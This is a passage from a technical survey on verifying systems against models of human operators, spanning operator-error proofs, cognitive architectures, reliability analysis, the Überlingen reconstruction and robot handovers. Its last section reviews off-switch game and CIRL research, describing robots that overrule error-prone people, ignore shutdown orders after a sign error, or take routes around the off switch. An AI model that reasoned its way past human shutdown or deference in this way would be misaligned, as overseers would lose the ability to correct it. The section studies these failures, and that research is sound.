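This covers far more behaviour than a proof for a perfect operator, and the analyst didn't have to guess which mistakes to include. But H₄ leaves out acting too early or too late, pressing two keys at once, and whatever people do when the procedure offers no next step. The model checker abandons a path at that point, whereas a real operator might restart the task or try something else.

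The property also covers only one kind of harm. An operator might make two errors, pressing X instead of E and then pressing Enter without noticing the wrong treatment on the screen. The patient would get X-rays instead of electrons, but the property would still hold because the spreader is in place.

The proof also does not give the probability that an operator makes no more than four errors. If each of ten key presses went wrong independently 1 percent of the time, five or more errors would occur about once in 40 million treatments. But errors can share a cause, and an operator who mistakes one screen for another may make several in a row.

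Analysts can also exclude particular errors that they consider uninteresting or impossible to correct. For example, when Bolton and colleagues add the condition that the operator never presses X by mistake, the original, dangerous machine passes the check with k = 1. The exclusion is legitimate if everyone who relies on the proof knows about it, but it doesn't make the machine any safer.

Raising k sharply increases the time and memory that checking needs. In a ten-step procedure with four wrong keys available at each step, there are 40 ways to press one wrong key, 720 to press two, 7,680 to press three and 53,760 to press four. When Bolton and colleagues tested tasks of one or two actions, the number of states and the checking time both rose roughly exponentially with k, and rose faster when the operator had more actions to choose from. Checking one two-action task, with 16 actions available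 and up to eight errors, exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory. They recommend starting with one error and adding more until the analysis has revealed enough or the computer runs out of memory.

A different check lets the modelled operator press any key at any time, so it doesn't need k. The redesigned machine might well pass it, because the machine's own test of its power level now prevents the accident. Many systems that leave people in control can't pass such a check, and it can also produce counterexamples that no real operator would act out.

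### What a cognitive architecture adds

Task models treat likely and absurd slips alike, whereas cognitive models derive errors from their causes. Bolton and colleagues describe earlier work in which formal cognitive models produced post-completion errors, where a person achieves the main goal but forgets the step that should follow, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. However, such models can produce only errors whose causes the modeller has included.

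Cognitive architectures supply many of these causes ready-made. ACT-R fixes how memory, vision and movement work, how they exchange information, and how the simulated mind selects one rule at a time. The modeller adds the rules for a particular task, the facts the simulated person knows, and settings such as how quickly memories fade. Soar fixes a cycle in which rules propose steps, the program selects one, and other rules carry it out. It also provides several kinds of memory and ways of learning, but the modeller again writes the rules.

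These additions matter as much as the architecture. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model of a person who may be hungry, thirsty or both. In the ACT-R version, a person who is both eats first because the modeller gave the rule for eating a higher value, not because ACT-R requires it.

Verifying an ACT-R model first requires an exact definition of what ACT-R does. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) points out that ACT-R's psychological theory is well defined, but that its rule system had no formal definition and has many implementations. A proof for one implementation may not hold for another.

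### What researchers have proved about ACT-R models

*But does it really do that?* (Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues, 2018) studies an ACT-R model of spatial reasoning. The simulated person reads that a is to the left of b and that c is to the right of b, then judges whether a is to the left of c. The researchers translated the model's rules into logical formulas and used a solver to prove that the simulated person can't get stuck in the first six steps. They then checked whether the simulated person remembers the right arrangement for each of 16 combinations of statements, and found one for which it doesn't.

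*On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, a later paper by Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, translates ACT-R into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Each rule and each remembered fact gets its own automaton. When a rule requests a fact from memory, the model checker tries every matching fact. For a model that adds numbers by counting, with 1,000 facts in memory and 999 counting steps, the full search took a little over four minutes. A spatial-reasoning model of about 40 rules took 0.15 seconds for every combination of statements. Model checking is therefore practical for these models.

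The speed comes partly from omitting activation from the translation. In full ACT-R, a memory's activation depends on how often the person has used it, and the person can't recall a memory whose activation is too low. Without activation, the simulated person never forgets anything that matches the request. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that faults found with perfect memory would still be there if activation were included, which makes the check useful for finding bugs. It is much less useful as a safety guarantee, because a simulated person who never gets stuck with perfect memory might get stuck after forgetting something. They suggest a small change to the automata that would allow occasional forgetting.

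Ganeriwala and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2026. They translated three small models by hand into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, but did not run the verification. One of the three models reproduces the fan effect, in which people who know many facts about a person or place take longer to recognise any one of them. ACT-R explains the delay by activation spreading more thinly. The translation leaves out activation, the mechanism that the original model was meant to demonstrate.

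### A verified copilot and an assumed pilot

A proof about a Soar program isn't always a proof about a model of a human. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used Soar to build an automated copilot for an air taxi. When one of three position sensors disagrees with the others, the copilot warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the warning. The researchers wrote a program that translates the copilot's rules into nuXmv, and verified, among other things, that the copilot switches sensors only if one has failed and the pilot agrees.

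The proof models the pilot only as a contract, a list of what the pilot will do. The most important clause is that the pilot answers every warning about an unreliable sensor, and the researchers left late and missing answers for future work. They do explain how the display can enforce some clauses. For example, if pilots should abort a landing only during the landing phase, the display can grey out that option at other times. For those clauses, the proof then depends on the display, which engineers can check, instead of on the pilot.

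The project's researchers found nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. In one case, the copilot's program didn't handle the pilot's answer to a warning. In another, the researchers had declared a variable with the wrong type, so nuXmv proved properties that were false. They noticed because the proofs were too easy. Rushby considers translation errors like this one the most common kind within verification work.

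### Why a good average fit is not enough

Researchers usually test an ACT-R model by running it several times and comparing its average error rate or response time with experimental data. This is a reasonable test of a psychological theory, but it doesn't show that the set H in a safety proof includes every real operator.

Suppose half of operators answer an alarm in one second and the other half in three. A model that always takes two seconds matches the average. If the deadline is 2.5 seconds, a model checker will prove that the modelled operator always answers in time, although half of the real operators are late. Comparing the spread of response times as well as the average would expose this error. But an experiment on a few dozen volunteers would still reveal little about the slowest operator in a thousand, or about a trained operator at the end of a night shift.

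Langenfeld and colleagues warn that a program can fit the data by accident even if it implements the theory incorrectly, which can lead researchers to accept a wrong theory.

Average data are better suited to probabilistic claims. In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) turned an ACT-R model of a driver on a multi-lane motorway into a Markov process, in which each state leads to the next with a known probability. They could then ask how often the modelled driver gets into danger, rather than whether that can ever happen.

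### Where error rates come from

The nuclear industry has long used human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how often operators make mistakes. In THERP, one of the oldest methods, the analyst divides a task into steps that either succeed or fail, and takes a basic error probability for each step from a table. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure and the quality of the instructions:

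error probability = basic probability × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

If the basic probability of pressing a wrong key is 0.001, and time pressure doubles it and confusing labels multiply it by five, the result is 0.01. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is typical. The result depends largely on how the analyst divides the task and which factors they decide to apply.

Probabilistic model checking can use such rates directly. Each choice in the model gets a probability, and the model checker calculates the probability of reaching a bad state. *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering*, by Bolton, describes how Zheng and colleagues combined the probabilistic model checker PRISM with Hollnagel's HRA method, CREAM, and applied them to dispensing medicines in a pharmacy.

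Suppose the operator of the original radiation machine presses X instead of E in 1 percent of electron treatments and always corrects the mistake, and in a tenth of those cases the beam becomes ready too soon. The patient then gets an unshielded X-ray in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of electron treatments. If the true rate of wrong key presses is ten times the estimate, so is the true rate of accidents. If an accident requires two independent errors and both estimates are ten times too low, the estimated accident rate is 100 times too low. For the redesigned machine, this sequence has a probability of zero whatever the error rate.

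### Predicted error rates and real crews

Two large studies compared HRA predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews in simulators. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) reports the lessons of the first, in which teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in accidents simulated at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the study's main phases covered nine actions after a steam generator tube ruptured and four after a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system.

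Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared the methods with one another, but this one compared them with data, as Boring, Forester and colleagues explain. This matters because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of "close to three digits" between the calculated and experimental results, which probably means a factor approaching 1,000. The calculations underestimated errors in one accident scenario and overestimated them in another, so no single correction factor would have fixed the predictions. The quality of an analysis also depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance and analysts filled the gaps differently.

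The second study took place in the United States. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2019) analyse both studies in *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance*. They include comparisons between analysts who used the same method. Such analysts can still reach different answers, so these comparisons help to separate the analyst's influence from the method's.

Simulator studies can test only fairly high error rates. If 20 crews perform an action and none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That result is consistent with a predicted rate of one failure in 1,000, but also with one in 20. The studies are therefore most informative about difficult actions at which several crews fail, and much less so about routine ones, for which HRA predicts very low rates.

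With this much uncertainty, a probability of failure that a model checker calculates to three decimal places is misleading. It is more useful to start with an acceptable failure rate and calculate how often operators may make mistakes. If the radiation machine may give an unshielded X-ray at most once in a million treatments, and the beam becomes ready too soon in a tenth of corrections, operators may press the wrong key at most once in 100,000 treatments. Few people would believe that any operator makes so few mistakes, so the designer knows to change the machine without needing an exact error rate. Analysts can also use a range of error rates instead of a single number.

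### Language models as the crew

Traditional HRA concentrates on individual operators, although crews often fail as teams. Simulations of work practice, such as Brahms, represent teams with hand-written rules. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a control-room crew with language models. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 play a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator. Each has a written role that covers its knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress. In each round they receive news about the reactor and respond in order of rank. Another language model then reads the conversation and scores the crew, for example on how long it took to find the right diagnosis.

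Xiao and colleagues validated the system on two accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A run passed if every score that applied to that accident fell within a range taken from the historical record. Ten of 23 usable runs passed for Three Mile Island and ten of 19 for Chernobyl. In the passing runs for Three Mile Island, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to find the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in 1979.

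This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in every run a hidden moderator, itself a language model, checked whether the crew's behaviour was historically plausible and, if not, sent private corrections to the agents. At Three Mile Island it often had to stop them from abandoning the wrong diagnosis too early. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that without the moderator the agents would have changed their diagnosis sooner than the real crew did. The delay of 134.8 minutes is therefore partly a result of instructions to be as slow as the real crew. The agents also had the names of the real operators, and the language model's training data almost certainly included accounts of both accidents.

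In all 42 usable runs, the simulated crew suppressed every dissenting view. Xiao and colleagues consider this consistency a strength, but human reliability analysts need to know how often crews fail, and they can't learn that from crews that always behave the same way. The only score that varied widely was the share of incorrect procedural decisions, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent and caused every failed run. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring rather than the crew, but this score is the closest to the error rate an analyst would want.

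Both test cases are famous disasters, so the validation can't show whether the simulated crew would succeed where real crews succeed. The accidents from the Halden study would be a better test, because real crews handled them in a simulator with varying success. Researchers could run the language models on the same accidents without a moderator and compare the results.

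## Simulations of work practice and of human-robot teams

Task models usually leave out how people interrupt each other, leave their desks and find ways round broken equipment. *Multiagent Work Practice Simulation* describes Brahms, a language that Clancey and Sierhuis of NASA developed to simulate how people actually work, including conversations, informal help, impromptu meetings and workarounds. *Agent Based Modeling of Collaboration and Work Practices* uses Brahms to simulate a day in the life of the International Space Station's crew.

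A Brahms model includes rooms and tools as well as people. A more abstract model might have a pilot simply "determine the altitude", whereas in Brahms the pilot moves to where the display is visible, perhaps presses a button, and reads the number, and each step takes time. Every simulated person, or agent, also has beliefs, which can differ from the facts of the simulated world. For example, a controller who hasn't looked at the radar for a minute still believes the aircraft are where they were a minute ago.

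### How a workframe runs

An agent acts according to rules called workframes. A simplified workframe for an air traffic controller whose phone line is dead might be:

- **Condition:** the controller believes that a flight is about to land and that the airport tower doesn't know.
- **Activity:** phone the tower, with priority 40.
- **Duration:** a random time between 20 and 30 seconds.
- **New belief:** the call has failed.

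At each clock tick, the simulator runs the highest-priority workframe whose conditions match the agent's beliefs. In NASA's model of a control room, answering a pilot who has just entered the sector has priority 60, so it interrupts a phone call, which the controller resumes later. Watching the radar has priority 5, so it has to wait. When the call ends, a new belief can trigger another workframe, such as asking an assistant for a different number. The controller can therefore overlook two converging aircraft even though the model has no rule for overlooking them.

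Modellers can also make a new belief uncertain. For example, a pilot might conclude with a probability of 70 percent that there is no need to check for a stall.

### From one run to every run

A single Brahms run uses one random duration for each activity, so it covers only one way the shift could go. *Aviation Safety*, by Rungta, Brat and colleagues, describes two ways to cover the rest. One of them reproduces the rules of Brahms in Java and uses Java PathFinder to explore every state the model can reach. This produces a graph of beliefs and facts that researchers can pass to other model checkers, such as PRISM. But in 2013 the Java version handled only some of Brahms's features, and storing the state of every agent took a lot of memory.

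For large models, they instead changed the Brahms simulator to work through the possible durations systematically. This supports the whole Brahms language, but the simulator has to run each path in full.

Model checking of human-robot teams began with space missions. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress, cites early work that combined models of teamwork with model checking to verify teams of astronauts and robots.

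What a proof of this kind shows depends on whether the property concerns the world or an agent's beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, recommend the second for autonomous machines whose programs, like Brahms agents, act on beliefs. With G for "at every moment" and B for "the agent believes", they replace

G ¬bad

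with

G B(¬bad).

Their reason is that any model of the real world contains assumptions that even the modellers may not know about. The approach is sensible for software that replaces a pilot, because engineers can test its sensors separately. It is much less reassuring for a model of a person, because a controller who hasn't noticed two converging aircraft also satisfies the second formula.

### The control room on the night of Überlingen

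*Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) uses Brahms to model the night of the Überlingen collision, when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. In the Zurich control room, one of the two controllers was on a break, so the other had to cover two workstations. Maintenance work had cut off the phones and disabled a visual collision warning on the radar. A late Airbus was about to land at Friedrichshafen, and the controller kept trying to phone the tower there.

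The modellers could switch each of these problems on or off. In test runs with a second controller on duty, or with a working collision warning, the aircraft did not collide. Clancey and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with every problem switched on, changing only the random durations, and the aircraft collided in 19 runs.

Comparing some of these runs with the accident report showed that the simulated people behaved unrealistically in several ways. The simulated controller noticed the conflict about two minutes before the real controller stepped in, because the modellers had assumed that a controller would act while the aircraft were still far apart. The real controller had testified that some of those distances did not yet call for action. Phone and radio calls lasted two to four seconds in the simulation, but 20 to 30 seconds in the transcript. In other runs the simulated controller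 was too inattentive, and missed aircraft less than ten nautical miles apart while looking at the display that showed them.

The modellers corrected all this to match the record. They also adjusted the flights and the controller's rule for choosing an aircraft so that the controller would always tell the Russian crew to descend, as happened that night. A Brahms agent can't act while listening, but the Russian crew had switched off the autopilot before the controller finished speaking, so the modellers shortened the controller's message.

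They then examined ten runs of the corrected model in which the aircraft were on a collision course. They counted a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a collision.

| When the controller intervened | When the Russian aircraft responded | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first TCAS alert | Before the TCAS advisory | 3 | No collision |
| Between the alert and the advisory | 5 seconds before the advisory | 1 | Missed by over 200 feet |
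| Between the alert and the advisory | At the same time as the advisory | 2 | Collision |
| Between the alert and the advisory | 4 or 5 seconds after the advisory | 2 | Missed by just over 100 feet |
| About 10 seconds after the advisory | After the DHL aircraft had begun to descend | 2 | Missed by over 600 feet |

A difference of about five seconds either way was enough to prevent the collision. Clancey and colleagues had not seen such sensitivity to timing in any Brahms model over the previous two decades.

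Rungta and colleagues searched the same model more systematically. Each path took about 15 minutes to compute, and they estimated that computing all of them would take weeks, so they tried only the shortest, median and longest duration of each activity. About a third of the paths ended in a collision. In the ten earlier random runs, the controller always finished dealing with the Airbus after the TCAS advisory, but on the actual night this happened before the first alert. The search found paths that had the real order and still ended in a collision.

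### What a reconstruction can show

None of these fractions estimates how likely the accident was. The 19 percent comes from a version with known errors. The two collisions in ten come from runs that the modellers steered towards the real events, and the "third" counts extreme durations as often as typical ones. All changes of belief in the model also happen with certainty, so the simulated people never draw a wrong conclusion by chance.

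The modellers adjusted the model until it resembled the accident, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model describes controllers in general. They also used the recorded descent rates, which guarantee a collision if both aircraft begin descending at the same moments as they did on the night of the accident. The more useful finding is that an instruction from the ground can do the most harm in the interval just before TCAS issues its advisory.

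The corrections may be the most important result for anyone using such a model to assess a new system. Experienced modellers who had studied the accident closely still began with a simulated controller who noticed the conflict two minutes too early and made phone calls that lasted three seconds. They found these errors because investigators had recorded the night almost second by second. No such record exists for a control room that hasn't been built, so the same errors could go unnoticed, and they would make the design look safer than it is.

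### A robot that hands over a table leg

Researchers can check a human model much more directly when the task is short and harmless enough to repeat with volunteers. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) studies BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the part, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot lets go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull.

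At least 95 percent of handovers had to succeed for factory use, though 60 percent was enough for a research prototype. Webster and colleagues tested the success rate with a model checker, a physical simulation and ten volunteers, who each attempted ten handovers.

| Method | First result | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | 87.8% |
| Volunteers | 88% | not repeated |

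Anyone using only the model checker would have approved the robot for the factory. The formal model assumes that the person never loses interest and always looks, holds and pulls correctly. It also assumes that each sensor reading is right 95 percent of the time, which was a guess. The robot can keep taking readings for 100 seconds before it gives up, so it almost always gets three correct readings together.

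The simulation's results were too pessimistic because of how it modelled the robot, not the people. The simulated robot dropped the part in 20 percent of attempts, while the real one dropped it in 3 of 100 separate tests.

Of the 12 failures with volunteers, two were dropped parts and three occurred because the motion-tracking system lost the part. In the other seven, the volunteer pulled too gently for the robot to detect. The simulated person had always pulled with at least 5 newtons of force, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. Webster and colleagues couldn't recover the volunteers' actual force from their data, so they lowered the simulated minimum by trial and error to 1 newton, where the failure rate was about the same as with volunteers. They also corrected the grip and the tracking.

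Correcting the formal model took more than new numbers. When they inserted the measured failure rates, the result stayed above 99.999 percent, because the modelled robot could still try again. But somebody who pulls gently probably goes on pulling gently, so repeated readings tend to fail together. They therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and added the dropped parts and a rare software crash that had appeared once in 500 simulations. The model checker's answer is then simply the product of the success rates for the pull sensor, the tracking, the grip and the software:

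0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

### How much the agreement proves

Webster and colleagues call their method corroborative because each technique checks the others, and disagreements between them help the researchers find mistakes. The simulation showed that the formal model had not allowed for parts being dropped, and tests with volunteers showed that the simulated person pulled too hard.

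The final agreement is less impressive because the researchers had fitted two of the three results to the third. They give the combined success rate as 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1, but that margin measures only how closely the methods agree. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80 to 93 percent. That is still enough to reject the robot for factory use, at least with people like these volunteers, who had all practised until they succeeded three times in a row. Eight of the ten had worked with robots before, but the lowest score, six out of ten, belonged to a postdoctoral roboticist.

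The revised formal model also treats the gentle pull as a sensor fault. The modelled person still does everything correctly, but the sensor sometimes fails to register the pull. This gives the right total for these volunteers, but the model has no setting for a person's strength, so it can't predict what would happen with frail users. Someone would have to measure the failure rate again for them.

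The study's evidence is weakest for a more serious safety requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The model checker found that this holds with probability 1, but the modelled person always behaves correctly. The researchers had also set the chance of the sensors wrongly detecting readiness to zero because they had seen no such error, which couldn't have occurred because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulation passed all 53 relevant tests, but it counted the person as ready whenever the sensors detected readiness. None of the three methods tested what the robot does when its sensors wrongly detect that the person is ready.

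Simulated people also kept further away from the robot than real people did. A speed limit applies when the robot is within 10 centimetres of a person. The two never came that close in 500 simulations, but they often did in the experiments, and the robot kept to the limit in all 90 tests that the researchers could assess.

### Requirements for a robot that dresses people

A robot that helps someone dress has to stay in close contact with that person, who may move, speak or get in its way at any point. Chakraborty and colleagues took 146 safety requirements that earlier researchers had derived from a hazard analysis of such a robot, and rewrote them in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates requirements into temporal logic. They split some requirements into several parts and removed duplicates, which left 117.

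Many of these make the robot respond to what people do, so that its safety depends less on their cooperation. For example, if the robot loses track of the user, it has to stop moving immediately. But "immediately" in the logic means at the same step of the model, which does not account for how long a real arm takes to stop.

Other requirements contained words such as "timely" and "high accuracy", which a model checker can't use, so Chakraborty and colleagues replaced them with numbers. The robot must take corrective action within 30 seconds and detect a potential collision with the user with a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers are informed assumptions based on the experience of an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. The researchers made no new measurements of people to support them.

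Measurements could change both numbers. Thirty seconds may be acceptable to a volunteer who can pull an arm out of a sleeve, but too long for somebody who can't. A robot that just meets the detection requirement misses one potential collision in ten, and whether a miss causes an injury depends partly on how the person reacts.

The formal version exposed problems that the original wording had hidden. An automatic check found that one requirement made the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately, while two others made it first consult several sources, such as speech and gesture. The check also found that the requirements did not fully specify the start of a session. Some requirements rely on users doing what the robot asks, and the check cannot determine whether they will. For example, the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a possible collision, and it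 must ask users not to move the garment it is trying to identify.

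## Alignment proofs that assume how people choose and judge

The models of pilots, nurses and controllers predict what people will do around a machine. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, also uses models of people to interpret what they do. An AI may treat a person's choice as evidence of their goals, or learn from a person's judgement of its answers. If the model of the person is wrong, the AI can pursue the wrong goals even when it predicts the person's next action well.

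### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot whose objective is whatever a person values, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot has a plan worth U to the person, and three options:

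- Act: it carries out the plan without asking, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer: it proposes the plan and waits. The result is worth U if the person allows the plan and 0 if the person presses the off switch.

Suppose the person is rational and allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either. Averaging over the robot's uncertainty about U gives

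E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The robot therefore never loses by deferring. It gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the plan is good.

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, and that the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The two main options are worth

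acting: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8,

deferring: 0.9(1 − e) − 0.1e = 0.9 − e.

Deferring is better only if e is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only to a person whose error rate is lower than the probability that its plan is bad. A robot that is 99 percent sure its plan is good will therefore overrule anyone who errs more than 1 percent of the time.

The limit is stricter when the plan's possible gain is larger than its possible loss. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90 percent sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The booking is worth something between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking than by letting the user decide. It would still lose nothing by hearing the answer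 if it were free to ignore it. But at an error rate of 2 percent it would book whatever the user said, so an assistant that is willing to learn from people may still not let them decide.

### When the robot misjudges the person

A real robot would have to estimate e. In the ±1 example, if the estimate is 0.02 but the true rate is 0.3, the robot defers and the average result is 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the estimate is 0.2 but the true rate is 0.02, the robot acts and the average result is 0.8 instead of 0.88. The second mistake lowers the average result by less, but it is worse for safety because bad plans go ahead in 10 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent if the robot had deferred.

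Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a "noisily rational" person, who allows a plan with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between U and 0. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

σ² × (average slope of the person's response to U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

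The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on the plan's value. The second is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random. The formula explains why a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's decisions reveal little about whether it is right.

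This model underestimates how often people make serious mistakes. With β = 2.2, the person errs about 10 percent of the time when the stakes are 1. If the plan were ten times as harmful, the formula would predict fewer than one error in a billion decisions. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. No positive β gives a harmful plan more than a 50 percent chance of approval, so the model is misspecified, at least if U is the command's real value. A model that fits would need to include people who approve a request without reading it.

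Later versions of the game use other kinds of error, but the robot usually still knows how error-prone the person is. For example, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) assumes that both players know the size of the random noise in the person's choices.

Neth's broader objection is that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying what people want, but once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. A robot with a sensible prior may be right to ignore a mistaken order, but the same reasoning from a strange prior may lead it to ignore a correct one.

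### A sign error and an ignored shutdown order

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of an error in the robot's formula for what people might value. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In a tenth of cases, a programming mistake has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

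A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that both possible values are better than being off. In 5 percent of cases the result is −50, which makes the average negative however well the person plays. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown order raises the average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, it takes that route.

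One reply is that designers can make such mistakes less dangerous by giving the robot a wider range of possible human goals. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that learned from a person's orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Robots that considered irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be. Those that lacked a feature the person cared about were too disobedient, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Carey objects that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is too much to compute. Programmers would need shortcuts, which could also contain mistakes.

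Milli and colleagues also proposed a test in which the robot obeys, say, the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one. If not, it keeps obeying. This test detects missing features, but it would not detect the flaw in a robot Carey describes, which treats two different actions as one. Whenever the person chooses the better action, the robot records the combined action, so its predictions seem perfect. When it starts acting for itself, it always performs the worse one.

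Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, and recommends giving the robot a reason to keep it. Carey thinks this is feasible within the same framework, so the objection is to relying on the theorem as the only safeguard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecified models to future work. They also pointed out that a robot with another source of information about people's goals might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference in this case as "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that it depends on which sources of information the robot has.

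The original theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is for the old system or the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the AI always asks, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it shares. Giving the user more information can even make an optimal AI defer less.

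A person can also be too quick to press the switch. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this type shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. One of them is that people never request an unnecessary shutdown.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

The off-switch robot learns from a single decision. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from a whole record of behaviour, and it most often uses the Boltzmann model. If the person chooses from a set of options C, and r(c) is the value of option c under some supposed goals, then

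P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every c′ in C).

The program tries out different goals and raises the probability of those that would have made the observed choices likely.

Suppose a person chooses A eight times and B twice, and the program considers two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1. If both were equally likely at first, the odds that A is better are exp(6β) to 1 after these choices. The odds are about 403 to 1 with β = 1, but only about 1.8 to 1 with β = 0.1.

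Either way, the program concludes that A is probably better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that a program with the wrong β still ranks plans correctly if it has full knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour. Milli and colleagues found a similar result for a robot that acts on the goals that best fit the person's orders. Changing β rescales all the estimated values without changing their order. This isn't guaranteed if the robot also uses prior probabilities.

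But β also determines how sure the program is, and therefore whether a robot asks before acting. At odds of 403 to 1, the chance of being wrong is about 0.25 percent, so a robot facing equal gains and losses would defer only to someone who errs less often than that. At 1.8 to 1, it would defer to anyone who errs less than 35 percent of the time. A robot that overestimates how reliable people's past choices were may become too confident to consult them.

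### Goals and biases that behaviour can't separate

The Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities if the signs of β and of every value are reversed. A person who usually picks what is best by their own goals therefore behaves identically to a person with the opposite goals who usually picks what is worst by theirs. The program finds the first explanation only because its designers required β to be positive.

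Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which gives the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from R. Someone who always takes the chocolate may love chocolate and choose well, hate it and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and follow a fixed habit. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't show which is right.

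Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the person's goals and how they choose actions. Adding two minus signs turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, so the two are almost equally simple. An explanation that treats the behaviour as a fixed habit is probably simpler than the true one, because it needs no goals. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the right answer.

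They conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions, such as that people mostly don't act against their own interests. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree on who is being irrational, so inferring goals may still be possible. But a guarantee based on inferred goals is harder to check than one based on reaction times, because behaviour alone can't rule out that someone has the opposite goals and the opposite biases.

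### How far a small modelling error can spread

Suppose the designers' assumptions are reasonable and their human model is nearly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a counterpart to the simulation lemma that would limit errors in the inferred goals in this case. They reached both a negative and a positive result.

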